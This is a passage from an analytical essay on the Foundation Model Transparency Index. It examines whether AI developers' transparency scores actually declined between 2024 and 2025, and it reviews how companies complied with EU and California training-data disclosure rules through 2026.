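But IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average just under 30, which is below the closed group. Writer similarly raises the closed group's average, and without it the remaining closed developers also average just under 30. So among the best-known developers, those that release their weights disclose different things but don't score higher overall. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned more points than most of the closed labs for disclosing how they build models, and fewer for disclosures about safety and use.

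Whether that result is fair depends on how the indicators are weighted. A researcher who wants to study or reproduce a model will get far more from DeepSeek's model weights and papers than from another company's whistleblower policy, yet the Index counts a whistleblower policy as much as open model weights. Wan and colleagues themselves call information about training data essential for reproducible research. A customer, a regulator or someone harmed by a model may reasonably have the opposite priorities. Stanford CRFM set out in 2023 to measure "comprehensive transparency", and equal weighting suits that aim because it doesn't favor one audience over another. It is still a choice, and it gives the downstream domain slightly more influence than the upstream one because the downstream domain has two more indicators.

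If upstream points had a weight of about 1.3 and all others a weight of 1, DeepSeek (32 points overall) would overtake OpenAI (35). DeepSeek would need an upstream weight of 2.75 to match Anthropic and 4 to match Google. Alibaba would need 2.8 to match OpenAI and almost 8 to match Anthropic. DeepSeek's place below OpenAI therefore depends heavily on equal weighting, but no modest change in the weights would lift it level with Anthropic or Google.

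### Disclosures required by law

The closed labs may not stay silent about their training data, because two laws now require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including Chinese developers, to publish a summary of its training data. Wan and colleagues matched their data indicators to the EU's template and expect scores to rise as a result.

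The gain in detail may be small, judging by Google's (2026) summary for Gemini, which appears to follow the EU template. The summary's ranges for audio are under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and more than 1 million hours. These are too wide to earn the Index's point for data size, which requires one significant figure. The descriptions of content, such as "photography, diagrams, and illustrations", are equally broad.

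California's law, AB 2013, goes further on paper by requiring developers to disclose the sources and owners of their datasets and the number and types of data points. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic and its peers don't seem to take the law seriously, and reports that Anthropic's filing appeared to be entirely AI-generated. Whether the filing names the datasets and their owners matters more than who wrote it. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba gave those names in the documents that Stanford scored.

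## Whether transparency declined between 2024 and 2025

The index's mean score fell from 58 in May 2024 to 40.69 in December 2025. Stanford HAI presented this as a decline in transparency and briefly noted that the criteria had changed. Wan and colleagues list four possible causes: changes in the indicators, the companies assessed, how information was gathered, and what companies disclosed about newer models. Only the last would mean that companies had become less transparent.

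### Changes in the list of companies

The researchers scored 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, but only nine appear in both editions. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact 2024 mean as 57.93, so the mean fell by 17.2 points in 2025. The table shows this drop in three steps.

| Group | Companies | Mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
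| Everyone in the 2024 edition | 14 | 57.9 | |
| The nine that stayed, 2024 scores | 9 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, 2025 scores | 9 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The nine plus four newcomers, 2025 scores | 13 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The five developers that left the index (Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and a partnership of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) had averaged 62.6. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. These changes account for about 11 points of the 17-point fall. They are not evidence that any company became more secretive, because none of these nine developers was scored in both years.

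The Chinese companies account for only a small part of the fall. Without DeepSeek and Alibaba, the 2025 mean would have been 42.8, still 15 points below the 2024 mean. xAI and Midjourney lowered the 2025 mean more, and excluding only those two would have raised it to 45.5.

The newcomers' low scores still help show how much the public can learn about today's prominent models. Leaving out DeepSeek and Alibaba would have made the industry look more open than it was. But their low scores don't show that companies disclosed less than they used to.

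### The nine companies in both editions

The remaining 6.1 points come from companies scored in both years. The table also gives 2023 scores for the six companies that the researchers have assessed every time.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
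| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Seven of the nine companies lost a combined 102 points, while IBM and Writer gained a combined 47. Meta and Mistral lost 66 of those 102 points. The median score fell from 55 to 41, more than twice as far as the mean, because the large gains at IBM and Writer offset part of the fall in the mean but not in the median. The gap between the highest and lowest scores widened from 34 points to 77.

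Mistral and Anthropic prepared their own reports in 2024 but left the work to the Index team in 2025, which tends to lower a score and makes the two years harder to compare. Among the seven companies that prepared their own reports in both years, the average fell only slightly, from 56.0 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025, although five of the seven scored lower.

Mistral also switched its flagship from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, to Medium 3, a closed one. The company lost all 15 of its upstream points. Some of its 37-point drop must reflect that switch and some probably reflects the missing report, but the totals can't show how much each contributed.

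### Changes to the questions

Only 9 of the 2025 indicators are unchanged from the first two editions. Another 36 are old indicators that the team modified, split or merged, and 55 are new. A company could therefore lose points even if it still disclosed everything it had disclosed before.

The capabilities indicator shows how the standard rose. In 2024 a company earned the point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". In 2025 it needed "a list of capabilities that were specifically optimized for during post-training", the stage after initial training in which a developer adapts a model to particular tasks. Wan and colleagues made the change because the old rule gave the point for statements as vague as saying that a language model can generate text. Seven of the 13 companies met the new rule.

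Some changes made points easier to earn. Companies now get an allowance for information that another party holds, and they have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the new example answers, according to Wan and colleagues. Part of its 31-point gain may therefore come from knowing what the scorers wanted. The researchers meant to raise the standard overall, and they probably did, but nobody has measured the effect on scores.

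There is a good argument for revising an index as its subject changes, and Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2024 that the United Nations had revised its Human Development Index several times without destroying confidence in it. But frequent revision makes trends hard to follow. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that AI companies should use uniform methods in their own reports from year to year so that readers can track performance, and the same applies to an index. The team could have scored the nine returning companies on both the old and new sets of questions in 2025, which would have shown how much of the fall in scores came from the new questions.

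### Information that companies withdrew

Better evidence of a decline comes from what companies wrote about the same subject in both years. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

| Company | Subject | Disclosure in 2024 | Disclosure in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
| AI21 Labs | Training compute | 6 × 10²³ operations | None |
| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | None |
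| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Nvidia H100 chips, but not how many |

AI21 Labs also stopped giving figures for energy use and carbon emissions, and pointed instead to its cloud providers' sustainability programs. Meta had published a technical report describing how it trained Llama 2, but it published none for Llama 4. It also no longer explained its training stages or the instructions it gave to people who created data.

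OpenAI also documented its enforcement in less detail. For GPT-4, it had explained how it combined human reviewers with automated classifiers to detect misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. For o3, Wan and colleagues found little more than a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if the prompt may break OpenAI's policies.

Neither the new questions nor the new companies can explain these withdrawals, which vary in importance. The public lost little when OpenAI stopped disclosing its use of Microsoft's cloud, which was common knowledge, but outsiders can't easily find out the size of AI21 Labs' training data. These are also examples the researchers selected, not a full count of what companies added and withdrew.

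Companies disclosed more in other areas. IBM became the only one of the 13 to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and to give outside parties such as auditors access to the data. Writer's score rose 16 points, 11 of them on downstream indicators. Anthropic published an analysis of a million consumer conversations with Claude. Eight of the 13 disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, some for the first time and in response to the Index. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing on this subject.

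The evidence that transparency actually declined is strong for Meta and fairly strong for OpenAI. The drops in score at Amazon, Anthropic and Google are small enough that the new questions could account for all of them.

### Participation

Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, the team contacted 19 developers, and 14 (74%) submitted reports. In 2025, it contacted 23, and only 7 (30%) submitted reports, all of which had taken part before.

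Part of this drop occurred because the team invited a different set of developers in 2025, including Apple, Nvidia and Adobe, which had never taken part. It is fairer to consider only the 14 developers that submitted reports in 2024. The researchers asked at least 11 of them again, and seven agreed. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI did not submit reports. So at most 64% of previous participants returned when asked, which is still a substantial loss after one year.

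A company with no report may still be cooperating. Anthropic, for example, discussed its draft scores with Wan and colleagues, though they can't tell whether it put in more or less effort than in 2024.

### Six companies over three years

The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 36 points in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Meta and OpenAI led this group in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. AI21 Labs moved from fifth place to first.

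The 2024 peak is partly a product of the method, since that was the only year in which all six companies prepared their own reports. Comparing 2025 with 2023 avoids the peak and shows an average gain of 7 points, but all of it came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which gained 41 and 27 points from very low starting scores. The average for the other four, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, fell from 44.5 to 38.3.

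The average score of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell between 2023 and 2025, even though the companies had two more years to improve their documentation and a published list of what to disclose. In 2023 the researchers relied on their own searches for all four companies, but in 2025 Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports, which should have raised their scores. Harder questions may have canceled out that advantage. Only Anthropic made a clear gain, from 36 to 46.

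### Why companies withhold information

Companies now more often admit that they are withholding information instead of leaving questions blank. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Anthropic said that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage.

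Google gave the most specific reasons. Besides its concerns about trade secrets and reverse engineering, it argued that details about training data could help people poison that data by planting harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. It also cited the lack of a standard method for reporting energy and emissions, and the difficulty of measuring some aspects of distribution and impact.

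The poisoning argument is reasonable for a list of websites but not for the total size of a dataset, which Google also withholds, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the number of tokens. The lack of a standard method for calculating emissions is a reason for a company to explain the method it used, and Meta still published an estimate of 1,999 tons for training Llama 4. The concern about trade secrets is harder to dismiss.

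Companies are less likely to mention the fear of lawsuits. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Wan and colleagues add that reporting a model's risks may increase a developer's liability if someone is harmed. They also link the withdrawals to the field's shift from research to commerce.

These pressures explain low scores better than they explain the decline, because OpenAI was already citing competition in 2023 when it withheld details of GPT-4. They also don't explain why companies' scores differ so much. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers selling mainly to businesses have more reason to disclose, because their customers take on some of the risk of using a model and want assurances about it. That fits IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, but Amazon has a similar business model and scored only 39.

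### Disclosure in 2026

The December 2025 edition was still the latest a year later, so no newer scores show whether the fall continued. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey of the field, repeats the drop from 58 to 40 and concludes that companies "grew less transparent". Its transparency section doesn't mention that most of the questions and several of the companies had changed. The report uses the same scores, so it isn't independent evidence of the decline.

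In its survey's chapter on research and development, Stanford HAI reports that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, and that the most capable systems are the least transparent. According to a summary by Fudan University, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made only four fully open source. This evidence covers fewer subjects than the Transparency Index, but it doesn't depend on the Index's questions or its choice of companies.

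Open-weight developers also disclose little about their training data. The survey cites an openness index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which only two models, K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think, earned any points for disclosing pretraining data. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 earned none. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

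Frontier AI developers still largely do not disclose their training compute. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, point out that most published figures for notable models are outside estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favor of transparency in September 2026. Their companies could easily act on this by publishing their compute totals, which they already have.

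Training data is the one area where the law has led to new documents. The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data took effect on August 2, 2025, nine days after the date on the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Compliance was slow. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI, Google and Mistral released new models that year with only brief descriptions of their data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) reports an exhaustive search that had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026.

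The number of published summaries grew as the date for penalties, August 2, 2026, approached. Maynard, who maintains a dataset of the summaries, counted them for 11 models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. xAI later published one for Grok 4.5. According to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, xAI's summary lists all six of the template's kinds of source and puts the training data in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. That is very little detail, but xAI had earned no points for training data in the 2025 Index.

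Chinese developers lagged behind in publishing summaries. When penalties began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* lists among the Chinese companies that had recently released models. DeepSeek seems to have published a summary since, because AIAL's tracker *GPAI Training Transparency*, which appears to be more recent, lists one and grades it D+.
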